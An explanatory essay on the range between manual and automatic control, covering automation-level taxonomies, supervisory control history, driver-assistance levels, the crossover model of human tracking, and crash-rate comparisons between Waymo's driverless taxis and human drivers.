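# Between manual and automatic control: what is known about humans and automation sharing a task

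## What lies between manual and automatic control

In *Automation*, Sheridan uses the word for everything that computers and machines do for people faster, more accurately or with less labour than people could themselves. Few automated systems run without people. Pilots set a course and watch the autopilot fly it, operators of chemical plants step in when an alarm sounds, and programmers read and approve the changes that a software agent has drafted. In each case a person and a machine share a task, and there are many ways to arrange who does what.

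In manual control, a person chooses and carries out every action, and no machine corrects the result. At the other end, in full automation, a machine does the whole task within stated conditions, and no person has to intervene. A passenger lift, for example, is fully automatic under ordinary conditions, but in a fire, firefighters take it over with a key.

Much of what lies between manual and automatic control is supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, monitors the automation and intervenes when necessary. Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, splits the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Different people may perform these functions at different times. For example, an engineer may plan and program a plant's controls years before an operator has to intervene.

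Several quite different arrangements lie between fully manual and fully automatic control. They may be harder cases than either extreme.

### Keeping a car in its lane

Lane keeping is a convenient example for the whole range from manual to automatic control, because it is simple and engineers have automated many parts of it.

A driver steering without help sees the car drift, judges how fast, chooses a correction and turns the wheel, many times a minute and mostly without thinking. Power steering makes the wheel easier to turn, but the driver still chooses the correction, so steering with it counts as manual control. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, so driving a car that has it is strictly speaking no longer manual control, though few drivers would describe it that way.

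A lane-departure warning uses a camera to track the painted lines. If the car nears a line and the driver has not signalled, the wheel vibrates or a tone sounds, but the driver still does all the steering. An advisory system also shows the driver what action to take, for instance with a left-pointing arrow on the display. Such advice is poorly suited to lane keeping, because the driver could correct the steering in the time it takes to read the arrow. It is much better suited to choosing a lane, and satellite navigation gives this kind of advice before a motorway exit.

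Time is a problem for approval too, because no driver could approve every small movement of the wheel. Designers therefore have to apply approval to a larger piece of driving, such as a lane change. Under approval, the car proposes to pull out past a lorry, the driver taps the indicator, and the car steers across. Under a veto, the car announces the lane change and makes it a few seconds later unless the driver cancels. The message can be the same in both cases, but if the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't respond, the car stays in its lane under approval and changes lane under a veto.

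In supervised lane keeping, the car steers continuously without needing the driver's approval, while the driver watches the road and takes the wheel if something goes wrong. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), United Nations Regulation 171 allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the system starts, if the car constantly monitors the driver. The driver remains responsible throughout.

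In traded control, a person and a machine do the same task at different times, handing it over to each other. For example, a car keeps its lane for twenty minutes while the driver reads, then signals the driver to take over before the exit. Regulation 157 covers "eyes-off" systems of this kind, and S&P Global notes that the manufacturer is liable while such a system is active. Supervised driving also involves a trade whenever the driver grabs the wheel, but the driver has to keep watching while the machine drives.

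In shared control, a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time. For example, a driver holds the steering wheel while a motor on the steering column pushes towards the middle of the lane, and the car follows the combined force. Because both steer throughout, control doesn't have to be handed over.

Nobody on board a driverless car steers or watches, but someone elsewhere may be involved. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on how to train and assess the remote assistants who support driverless vehicles, and described their work as an important operational function (AVSC, 2026). Whether a car with a remote assistant meets the definition of full automation depends on what the assistant does. An assistant who suggests a way round a closed road after the car has stopped safely by itself is not rescuing it, but one who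 has to catch the car's errors while it is moving is supervising it from a distance.

Each of these steps, up to supervised driving, moves some work from the driver to the machine. Shared control does not fit into that order, because the motor may push so weakly that the driver hardly notices or so strongly that the driver can barely resist.

### From the Fitts list to the ten levels

The best-known early guide to dividing work between people and machines is a list that the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951, in a report on air navigation and traffic control. They judged that people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine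 work, calculating, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. The list was later nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Some entries are now outdated, especially pattern perception. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) object to the approach as well as the entries. They argue that people and machines cannot simply divide up the work, because each can strengthen the other's abilities and make up for the other's limits.

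The Fitts list assigns each function to one side or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had a problem that did not allow this. They were reviewing the remote control of underwater vehicles, and especially of the vehicles' arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the depths at which they could no longer work safely, many undersea jobs were different each time, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do such jobs alone. A computer that gave partial help to a human operator was the practical choice, and Sheridan and Verplank ranked the kinds of help in ten levels. In the condensed form that Johnson and colleagues reprint, the levels are roughly these:

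1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
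8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. The computer decides and does everything, and the person has no part.

In the lane-change example, approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. A lane-departure warning is harder to place because it signals a danger without offering options. Shared steering has no obvious place either, because the condensed list describes a one-time decision and steering is continuous.

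Engineers have stretched the list far beyond its purpose. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original was a three-page table with separate columns for what the person does and what the computer does, and that its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". They also doubt that the levels form a true ranking. A computer that filters the options without letting the person find out what it left out is only at level 3, yet it may have more influence over the outcome than it would at level 5, where a well-informed person can refuse. Levels 7 to 9 raise a different problem because they differ only in the machine's reporting, not its action. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. Researchers still dispute whether a system's level predicts how well its operator will perform.

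The MIT laboratory where Sheridan and Verplank worked also distinguished sharing control from trading it. In sharing, the computer can relieve the operator by making the work easier, or extend the operator's performance beyond its usual limit. In trading, the computer can back up the operator in case of failure, or replace the operator.

In one of the laboratory's experimental systems, an operator and a computer traded control of a robot arm. The operator first guided the arm to a nut and recorded the position, then used dedicated buttons to enter a short program that told the arm to grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. Once the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator. The operator could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.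 By then the arm had usually moved, so its position no longer matched the stick's, and the system had to resolve the mismatch before manual control could resume.

### Four stages

The ten levels deal mainly with choosing and acting, but a person or machine must first gather information and make sense of it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Designers can set the level of automation for each stage independently. A lane-departure warning system heavily automates the first two stages (a camera finds the lines and software estimates when the car will cross them) and leaves the last two to the driver.

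Diabetes treatment shows how the parts of a task can be automated separately. A person who injects insulin has to measure their blood sugar, predict where it is heading, choose a dose and deliver it. A sensor under the skin can measure blood sugar every few minutes. Software can project the trend and sound an alarm before the level falls too low. A dose calculator can recommend a number of units, and a pump can deliver them. Each of these tools is useful without the others.

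One patient with diabetes might wear a sensor with a predictive alarm but decide on every dose and inject it by hand. Another might prick a finger to measure blood sugar and have a pump that delivers insulin on a fixed schedule. Asking which treatment is more automatic makes little sense, because the first automates the early stages and the second automates the last one. Some newer systems connect all the parts, so that the pump adjusts the background dose from the sensor's readings, but many users still have to enter their meals. A single scale from manual to automatic would put all three patients somewhere in the middle and hide which stages each has automated, which a doctor would want to know.

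Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility and other potentially useful human factors concepts*, find the four stages helpful but argue that one continuous spectrum, from fully manual to fully automated, conveys the essentials more efficiently. They divide it into assisted, semi-automated, highly automated and fully automated regions. A car that controls either its speed or its steering is semi-automated on their scheme, and cars that combined adaptive cruise control with lane keeping were already entering the highly automated region. They concede that the spectrum simplifies strongly and that detailed design needs more precise descriptions, which seems a fair assessment.

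### The six driving levels

The scale most drivers have heard of is in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), or J3016. The engineering society's scale has six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as heavy motorway traffic, and a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also copes with its own failures, within limits such as a particular city centre, and a Level 5 system does the same without such limits. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*, uses Waymo's driverless cars as the example of Level 4.

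SAE International excludes warnings from the scale because they automate none of the driving, and emergency braking and lane-keeping interventions because they are momentary. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, nevertheless put lane keeping assistance at Level 1, and at Level 2 when it runs alongside adaptive cruise control. They probably mean systems that centre the car continuously, whereas SAE means occasional steering corrections, but a car buyer could hardly guess that from the name. More broadly, they object that people read the levels as a ranking, although the standard calls them "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they label different kinds of system. They add that the scale barely accommodates shared control and, citing earlier work, that only Levels 0 and 5 are clear to consumers.

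The April 2021 edition is still the latest in the standards catalogues, which list no revision from 2025 or 2026. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), its main changes were a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which its catalogue has marked "to be revised". A joint ISO/SAE revision is in preparation and, according to the German standards institute, began in August 2023.

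### What the person knows

Two drivers using the same level of automation can differ greatly in how well they are following what happens on the road. Researchers call this situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver with good situation awareness sees that the lane markings have faded and that a lorry is alongside, understands that the camera may lose the line, and expects the car to wander towards the lorry. Steering by hand maintains much of this awareness, because nobody can steer for long without looking at the road. A driver who has been reading for twenty minutes has to build it up after the car asks them to take over, while the car is still moving.

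## How the balance has shifted since the 1980s

Pilots and power-station operators became supervisors of machines decades before drivers did. In 1983 the US National Research Council devoted one of the six chapters of *Research Needs for Human Factors* to supervisory control. That year, nine specialists, chaired by Sheridan, met to discuss how to study it. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) published the group's conclusions in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. They wrote that over the previous decade the operator had been turning into the supervisor of a machine that otherwise ran itself. This reduced manual work, but the system still depended on the operator's decisions and was vulnerable to errors in them.

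### Supervisors in the 1980s

The supervisor's work came in bursts and called more for thinking than for quick hand-eye coordination. In a nuclear power station, for example, electronic safeguards responded automatically to the most extreme faults, such as by injecting coolant at high pressure. The operators had to take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening faults entirely themselves. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, people still handled unusual situations partly because nobody could write equations for them or specify what counted as a good result. So the operator mostly watched while the plant ran normally and got the hardest work when it didn't, a difficulty central to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*.

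The layers of machinery between the operator and the plant added to the problem. The operator could ignore what the lower layers were doing in normal running, but during a fault the layers made it hard to find out what state the plant was in.

Airline crews shrank as their work changed. Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* lists five people in a 1950s cockpit: a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. The Boeing 767, which entered service in 1982, needed two. Its computers monitored the engines and other systems, which had been the flight engineer's job, and the pilots could type in a route for the aircraft to follow. Pilots spent less time steering and more time entering instructions, checking them and monitoring the aircraft.

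How much work a computer saved also depended on whether the operator trusted it. An operator who had little trust in it would spend time checking the lower-level systems, and beyond some point would find it more efficient to do the job by hand. Others trusted the computer too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators could do a task themselves or leave it to a computer. Some left it to the computer, even though readily available evidence showed that they were better and faster than the computer.

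Designers could offer little help. The workshop's members divided the history of control design since the Second World War into three waves. In the first, designers concentrated on fitting displays and controls to human eyes, ears and limbs. In the second, they learned to analyse person and machine as a single loop, in which each responds to the other. The third wave came with computers that could run a process themselves. The members were confident that designers could handle the first two waves, which covered manual control, but they called themselves and their colleagues "neophytes" in the third. Government and industry were adopting the new systems even though the members knew little about the strategies supervisors used, how best to divide the work or how errors arose.

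### Dividing the work while it is going on

The Fitts list had encouraged designers to divide the work once, when they designed the system. During the 1990s researchers increasingly studied adaptive automation, in which the division changes during the work. For example, the machine might take over a task when the operator is overloaded and hand it back when things are quiet. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the idea to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960 and date several early proposals to between 1985 and 1988. The proposals lacked experiments, which a US Navy programme on "intelligent cockpits" then helped to fund. Studies published in 1996 and 1997 found that adaptive automation could reduce complacency (too much reliance on the machine) and even out the operator's workload, at least in part.

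The person in such a system no longer had a fixed job. By the end of the decade, an experimental assistant for Apache helicopter pilots let them negotiate with the automation over who would do which flight task. The computer also had to detect when the person wanted help. This was hardest in the most automated cockpits, because a pilot who is only monitoring does almost nothing a computer can observe. Researchers therefore tried to estimate the pilot's workload from brain, heart and eye signals.

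Hancock and colleagues did much of this research themselves, and they present it as a success in their introduction. In his own contribution to the article, Hancock is more cautious and calls the change "still controversial". Two of his co-authors, Parasuraman and Wickens, had worked with Sheridan on the four-stage model of 2000, which graded automation more finely.

### Robots, cars and untrained users

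For *History and future of human-automation interaction* (2019), Janssen, Donker and colleagues searched fifty years of the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* for articles with "automation", "automated" or "autonomous" in the title, abstract or keywords. The last column below gives those articles as a share of everything the journal published in the period.

| Period | Articles found | All articles | Share |
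|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 13 | 334 | 3.9% |
| 1980–1989 | 82 | 696 | 11.8% |
| 1990–1999 | 37 | 764 | 4.8% |
| 2000–2009 | 49 | 728 | 6.7% |
| 2010–2019 | 37 | 727 | 5.1% |

About 25 of the papers from the 1970s and 1980s were about automated psychological tests, and the most cited papers from the 1980s were about extracting experts' knowledge so that a computer could use it. The peak in the 1980s therefore was not simply a burst of interest in cockpits and control rooms. The meaning of "automation" has also changed, since a questionnaire on a computer once counted as automation and hardly anyone would call it that now.

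The search had other limits, most of which Janssen and colleagues acknowledge. It missed relevant papers that used other terms and included irrelevant papers that used the search terms. They ran it on 14 January 2019, so the last period is missing almost a full year. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how much research there was on people working with automation, and they don't show how much automation people were using.

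The three trends the review draws from titles and abstracts are more useful, although its authors call their reading subjective and don't claim it covers the whole field. The first is a move into work where a late or wrong response can be disastrous, such as running a power plant or monitoring a flight. Papers on such work appeared in every decade, but particularly in the 1990s and early 2000s. The second trend, visible from the 2000s, is a move towards machines that sense and act in the physical world, such as robots and cars. The third is a growing number of users who have no training and often little idea of how the automation works or where it fails.

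The private car shows all three trends. An airline pilot trains for a particular type of aircraft and is tested on it regularly, whereas a car buyer can start using automated steering on the drive home from the dealer. General Motors has sold Super Cruise, a hands-free system that the driver must supervise, since 2017, according to AP's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*. Its users took on a job rather like that of the plant operator in 1983, but without the operator's training. In their review, Janssen and colleagues mention the first fatal crash of a partly automated Tesla Model S, whose driver had been visually distracted for a long period shortly beforehand. Nobody knows what distracted the driver, but Janssen and colleagues suggest that misplaced trust in the car may have played a part.

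### Doctors and programmers as supervisors

By 2025 supervisory work had also spread to medical consultations and programming. Some doctors were using software that drafts the medical note from the audio of a consultation, which the doctor then corrects and signs. This is control by approval, and the doctor's work shifts from writing the note to checking it.

Software agents have let programmers hand over longer stretches of work. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that reads a program, edits its files and runs commands to test the result. By default it asks for permission before it changes a file, but the user can give permission in advance. An agent with such permission can work for a long time, in some cases for hours, while the programmer does something else. The programmer sets the task, perhaps intervenes a few times, and reviews the result. This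 closely resembles supervisory control in the strict sense that Sheridan and Hennessy defined in 1984, in which the computer acts on new information fairly independently, with only "blanket authorization" and occasional adjustment from the supervisor.

### Crews, cars and taxis in late 2026

Passenger airliners still have two pilots, more than forty years after the Boeing 767. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to examine whether one would be enough. According to Forbes, Airbus expected the technology to be ready in some of its aircraft by 2025. Realtid's *En pilot i cockpit* reports that in June 2025, after several years of research, EASA concluded that flying with one pilot could not yet be shown to be as safe as flying with two. The conclusion also covered a more modest plan, in which one of two pilots leaves the cockpit for part of the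 flight. It was enough to keep the second pilot on board, although it did not prove that having one pilot at the controls is more dangerous.

Supervised driving has spread faster. By October 2026, AP reports, GM was offering Super Cruise on more than 20 models.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some places. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to regulator's data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

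People still help these cars remotely. From July to September, Waymo recorded 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California, about four for every hundred rides. The rate was 4.9 stops per thousand miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so the remote staff's work seems to grow with the distance driven, including the nearly half of Waymo's miles driven without passengers. The total doesn't separate cars that needed a suggestion from cars that needed rescuing, so it doesn't show whether the service counts as full automation. Specialists who met in 1983 described a similar arrangement, in which a single supervisor looked after many automatic systems, and considered it a proven way to organise control.

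### Control handed back

Several recent changes don't fit a steady move towards full automation, even though cockpits once held five people and some taxis now have no driver.

National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* reports that on 28 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced it would end the exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The exemptions dated from 1984, according to aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle*. The FAA had found incomplete records, improper training and falsified checks. It also estimated that, with one pilot on board, these jets had accidents about twice as often as Citation models in a lighter certification class. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison can't show how much a second would help. The case shows that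 required crews sometimes grow, but it is only weak evidence about automation because the FAA's reasons had nothing to do with it.

Private cars provide the clearest reversals. In 2025 and 2026 three large carmakers dropped or postponed their eyes-off Level 3 systems.

Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Ram, said in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready for use. By August it had shelved the system because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand, three people told Reuters (*Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The company confirmed that it had never launched the system, but blamed only the limited market and did not say it had cancelled the programme. In *Stellantis pauses launch of automated driving tech*, its spokesperson told Ramseth that the company would go ahead once the market became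 more receptive.

Mercedes-Benz had got further, introducing Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023, where it was the first system of its kind on sale. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported that the company had put it on hold by January 2026. The American version worked only up to about 40 mph and on certain roads, so it was most useful in slow traffic. Jörg Burzer, the company's technology chief, later said that Mercedes had moved too early. According to Perez's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, the company now plans to skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4, which Burzer does not expect in a production Mercedes until after 2030.

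BMW's case best shows what drivers gained and lost. From March 2024, the company offered Level 3 driving on the 7 Series in Germany for 6,000 euros. The system worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways, and BMW advertised it in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* as the first that could also drive in the dark. BMW left it out of the revised 7 Series in 2026. The company's supervised system allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, and the driver can confirm a suggested lane change by glancing at the mirror. On the smaller iX3, the package that includes the supervised system costs 1,450 euros, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

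A BMW driver who switches from the first system to the second has to watch the road again and is responsible for the driving throughout. But the second system can steer on a fast motorway as well as in a traffic jam, so the car may well steer for more of the journey than before. It is therefore hard to say which way BMW moved on a single scale from manual to automatic.

The carmakers' reasons were mostly commercial. BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said too few customers would pay for Level 3. S&P Global adds that the systems regularly switched themselves off, which disappointed buyers. None of this shows that drivers were unable to take over safely. But the cost of Level 3 is partly tied to the handover, because the car needs extra sensors, and duplicate brakes, steering and power supplies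 so that a single fault can't cause a loss of control. A car whose driver is watching the road can rely on the driver for part of that protection.

BMW is still developing Level 3, mainly with China in view, but Post expects advanced supervised systems to become the norm in ordinary cars.

Driverless services have cut back too. In 2023 a car from Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, struck and dragged a pedestrian, and GM closed the business in late 2024 (NDTV Profit, *GM Is Getting Back Into Self-Driving Cars With 2028 Cadillac SUV*). Waymo took a milder step in 2026, when it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months and then brought them back gradually from the end of July. The pause reduced automation by limiting the conditions in which the cars drove themselves, without putting drivers back in them.

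GM has since returned to the idea that BMW and Mercedes set aside, and plans to sell a Cadillac in 2028 that lets the driver look away on selected motorways. Several competitors are aiming for the same year. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst interviewed by AP, expects buyers to be more willing to pay once a car frees up some of their time. BMW's experience seems to contradict him, but its system freed up time only in slow traffic, while the new ones are meant for motorway speeds.

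Sterling Anderson, who leads product development at GM and earlier worked on Tesla's Autopilot, argues that expecting drivers to be ready at a moment's notice has not worked. Jacobs reports in *General Motors to launch eyes-off self-driving Cadillac Escalade IQ* that GM's planned car will still call on the driver when it approaches an exit or meets something it can't handle. If the driver doesn't respond, the car is supposed to find a safe place and stop.

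## What is known about the two ends

People understand a control arrangement well if they can predict its performance from a description of the task before the system exists, as a structural engineer can calculate from drawings how much weight a bridge will carry. Counting accidents afterwards also produces knowledge, but only about the places and conditions the count covered. The best case for calling manual control well understood in this predictive sense comes from research on steering and tracking that began in the 1950s.

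### Predicting how a person steers

In a typical tracking experiment, a person uses a stick to hold a marker on a target while a disturbance keeps pushing it away, much as a driver keeps a car in its lane in a gusty wind. The American engineer Duane McRuer wanted a formula for how the person responds, but people adapt their responses to the vehicle.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how a person's corrections depend on what the control stick sets. If the stick sets the vehicle's position directly, the person smooths out their corrections. If it sets the speed, the person moves the stick in proportion to the error. If it sets the acceleration, the person has to respond to how fast the error is growing as well as its size, or the correction comes too late. A car's position in its lane behaves roughly like this third case, so a driver has to correct for where the car is heading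 as well as where it is.

In all three cases, the person and vehicle together respond in much the same way. The psychologists Jagacinski and Flach accept that a human tracker is "clearly nonlinear", meaning that doubling the error doesn't just double the response. They think researchers are more likely to find something constant if they study the person and the surroundings as a unit. They also think simple linear models can still give reasonable predictions in some situations.

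McRuer's crossover model describes that unit. Near one particular frequency, person and vehicle together behave like

Y(jω) = ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

- Y is the combined response: how large a correction follows an error, and how late it comes.
- ω is the frequency at which the error swings back and forth, in radians per second. One full swing is 2π, or about 6.3, radians.
- ω_c is the crossover frequency, at which the correction is exactly as large as the error. The correction is larger than the error for slower swings and smaller for faster ones.
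- τ is the delay in seconds while the person sees the error, reacts and moves.
- e is the base of natural logarithms and j is the square root of −1. Engineers use them together to keep track of timing.

In *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, Jackson describes the same formula as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. The gain is ω_c, the integration is the division by jω (the correction keeps building up while the error lasts), and the delay is e^(−jωτ).

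If the delay is 0.25 seconds and the crossover frequency is 4 radians per second, the error swings once every 1.6 seconds. At that frequency the correction is the same size as the error, so whether the swing dies out depends on timing. The integration makes the correction lag the error by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. The delay adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 radian, or 57.3°. If the total lag reached 180°, the person would be pushing with the swing instead of against it, and the swing would never die out. The phase margin is the additional lag needed to reach that point, here 180° − 90° − 57.3°, or about 33°.

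If the person tries harder and reacts more strongly to every error, the crossover frequency rises and the margin shrinks. The margin reaches zero when the crossover frequency is π/(2τ), or about 6.3 radians per second. Beyond that, each correction makes the next error bigger.

The formula also gives the size of the remaining error. With the same numbers, steering cuts a slow sway of 1 radian per second to about a quarter of the size it would have been without steering, but makes a sway of 4 radians per second about 1.8 times as large.

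### From the formula to the aircraft

According to *Model of the Control Error in Manual Tracking* (2013), engineers first applied the model to the design of aircraft controls. The model is useful there because a slow actuator or flight computer adds its own delay to the pilot's. In the example above, an extra 0.14 seconds would use up the whole margin, and the aircraft would start to oscillate even though neither the pilot nor the aircraft was faulty on its own. Pilots can avoid this by reacting more gently, but they often can't do so during a landing or in-flight refuelling.

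Engineers correct such aircraft in ways consistent with the formula. In Hancock and colleagues, Jagacinski lists lowering the sensitivity of the controls, which reduces ω_c, and reducing lags, which reduces τ. He also mentions filtering the airframe's resonant frequencies out of the pilot's movements, though the simple formula has no term for resonance.

Tracking therefore passes the test quite well. A designer can make these calculations from the equations of an aircraft that nobody has flown, but the pilot's values must come from earlier experiments on people doing similar tasks.

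However, the model covers only a small part of what pilots and drivers do. It assumes that a person responds to the present error, but a driver who sees a bend coming can turn the wheel before there is any error. It also doesn't predict whether the driver will overtake on the bend or whether a pilot will divert to another airport. Jagacinski points out that models of decisions and models of control have a lot in common, and that a control task is itself a series of decisions. But nobody can yet calculate how often drivers will make a bad decision. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives a rate of 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles for human drivers in parts of California, Arizona and Texas, based on a count of 900,509 involvements.

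### Machines in predictable surroundings

The same calculation works when a machine does the steering. The machine's first advantage is speed, since a controller with a delay of 0.02 seconds could have a crossover frequency of 50 radians per second and still keep the 33° margin that a person has at 4 radians per second. Its second advantage is consistency, since its settings stay where the engineer put them, while a person's responses vary with effort, practice and tiredness.

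Feedback theory can then guarantee that the error will stay below a figure the engineer can calculate in advance, but only if the vehicle's behaviour stays within stated limits and no disturbance exceeds a stated size. The guarantee covers every combination of conditions within those limits, including untested ones. Testing is still necessary because the mathematics can't establish that the real surroundings will stay within the limits.

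Testing is a poor substitute for such a proof. If a machine completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 3 trials in 1,000. That may be good enough for a machine that sorts parcels, but not for a lift. A lift is safe mainly because it runs in a closed shaft, with a known maximum load, and its designers could list nearly everything that might go wrong.

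In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) similarly consider full automation achievable where people can predict the surroundings accurately and accept the consequences of a failure, as with a conveyor belt. They argue that in more complex and unpredictable surroundings, some human control is necessary for adequate performance. They call it a myth that robots could be fully autonomous always and everywhere.

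Roads are far less predictable than lift shafts, and the newest driving software is also harder to analyse. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a shift from written driving rules to large models that learn to drive from data. To prove something about such a model, an engineer must describe all the camera images it might receive, and nobody knows how to limit those the way one limits the load in a lift. Proofs exist for small networks, and a designer can add a simple, well-analysed controller that overrides a learned one near an obstacle, but neither provides a guarantee for a whole journey through a city.

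The label "fully automatic" doesn't help predict how well a system drives either. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed for Level 4, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for. Its crash rate was about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of the average human driver. They also found dangerous situations that nobody had known it couldn't handle. It is encouraging that testing revealed these faults before the system carried any passengers.

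### The record of driverless taxis

Without a proof, the only way left to judge a driverless car on public roads is to count its crashes. The newest peer-reviewed count covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove with nobody behind the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's own researchers, used police reports and state mileage figures to compare the taxis with human drivers. The largest improvement was at intersections, where the taxis had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, according to Human Progress.

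Teoh and his co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, so their paper is an outside check, although it is still a preprint. Until 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To make the two sets of records comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged the answer to be yes or maybe for about 22% of the crashes.

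Waymo was the only operator with usable mileage data. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times.

Waymo also publishes running totals, which reached 271.3 million driverless miles in June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. For injury crashes of any severity, its figures can be set beside those of the IIHS researchers:

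| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all cities, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, all cities, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

The overall reductions are almost the same, even though the rates behind them differ by more than a factor of two. For San Francisco, the human crash rate Waymo used is over five times the one the IIHS researchers used. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. The IIHS researchers used police reports for the wider urban area, without any allowance. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, but it means the size of the advantage in a single city depends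 heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison.

Empty taxis are another complication. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 had nobody on board who could be injured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all operators, estimates how much this matters. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. For occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Only 80 of the crashes involved occupied driverless cars, so the estimate is rough. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This makes it hard to attribute the whole advantage to empty seats.

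The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider it a fair benchmark for how people actually drive, but not for how well they could drive. The average also includes old cars, though this has only a small effect on the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models.

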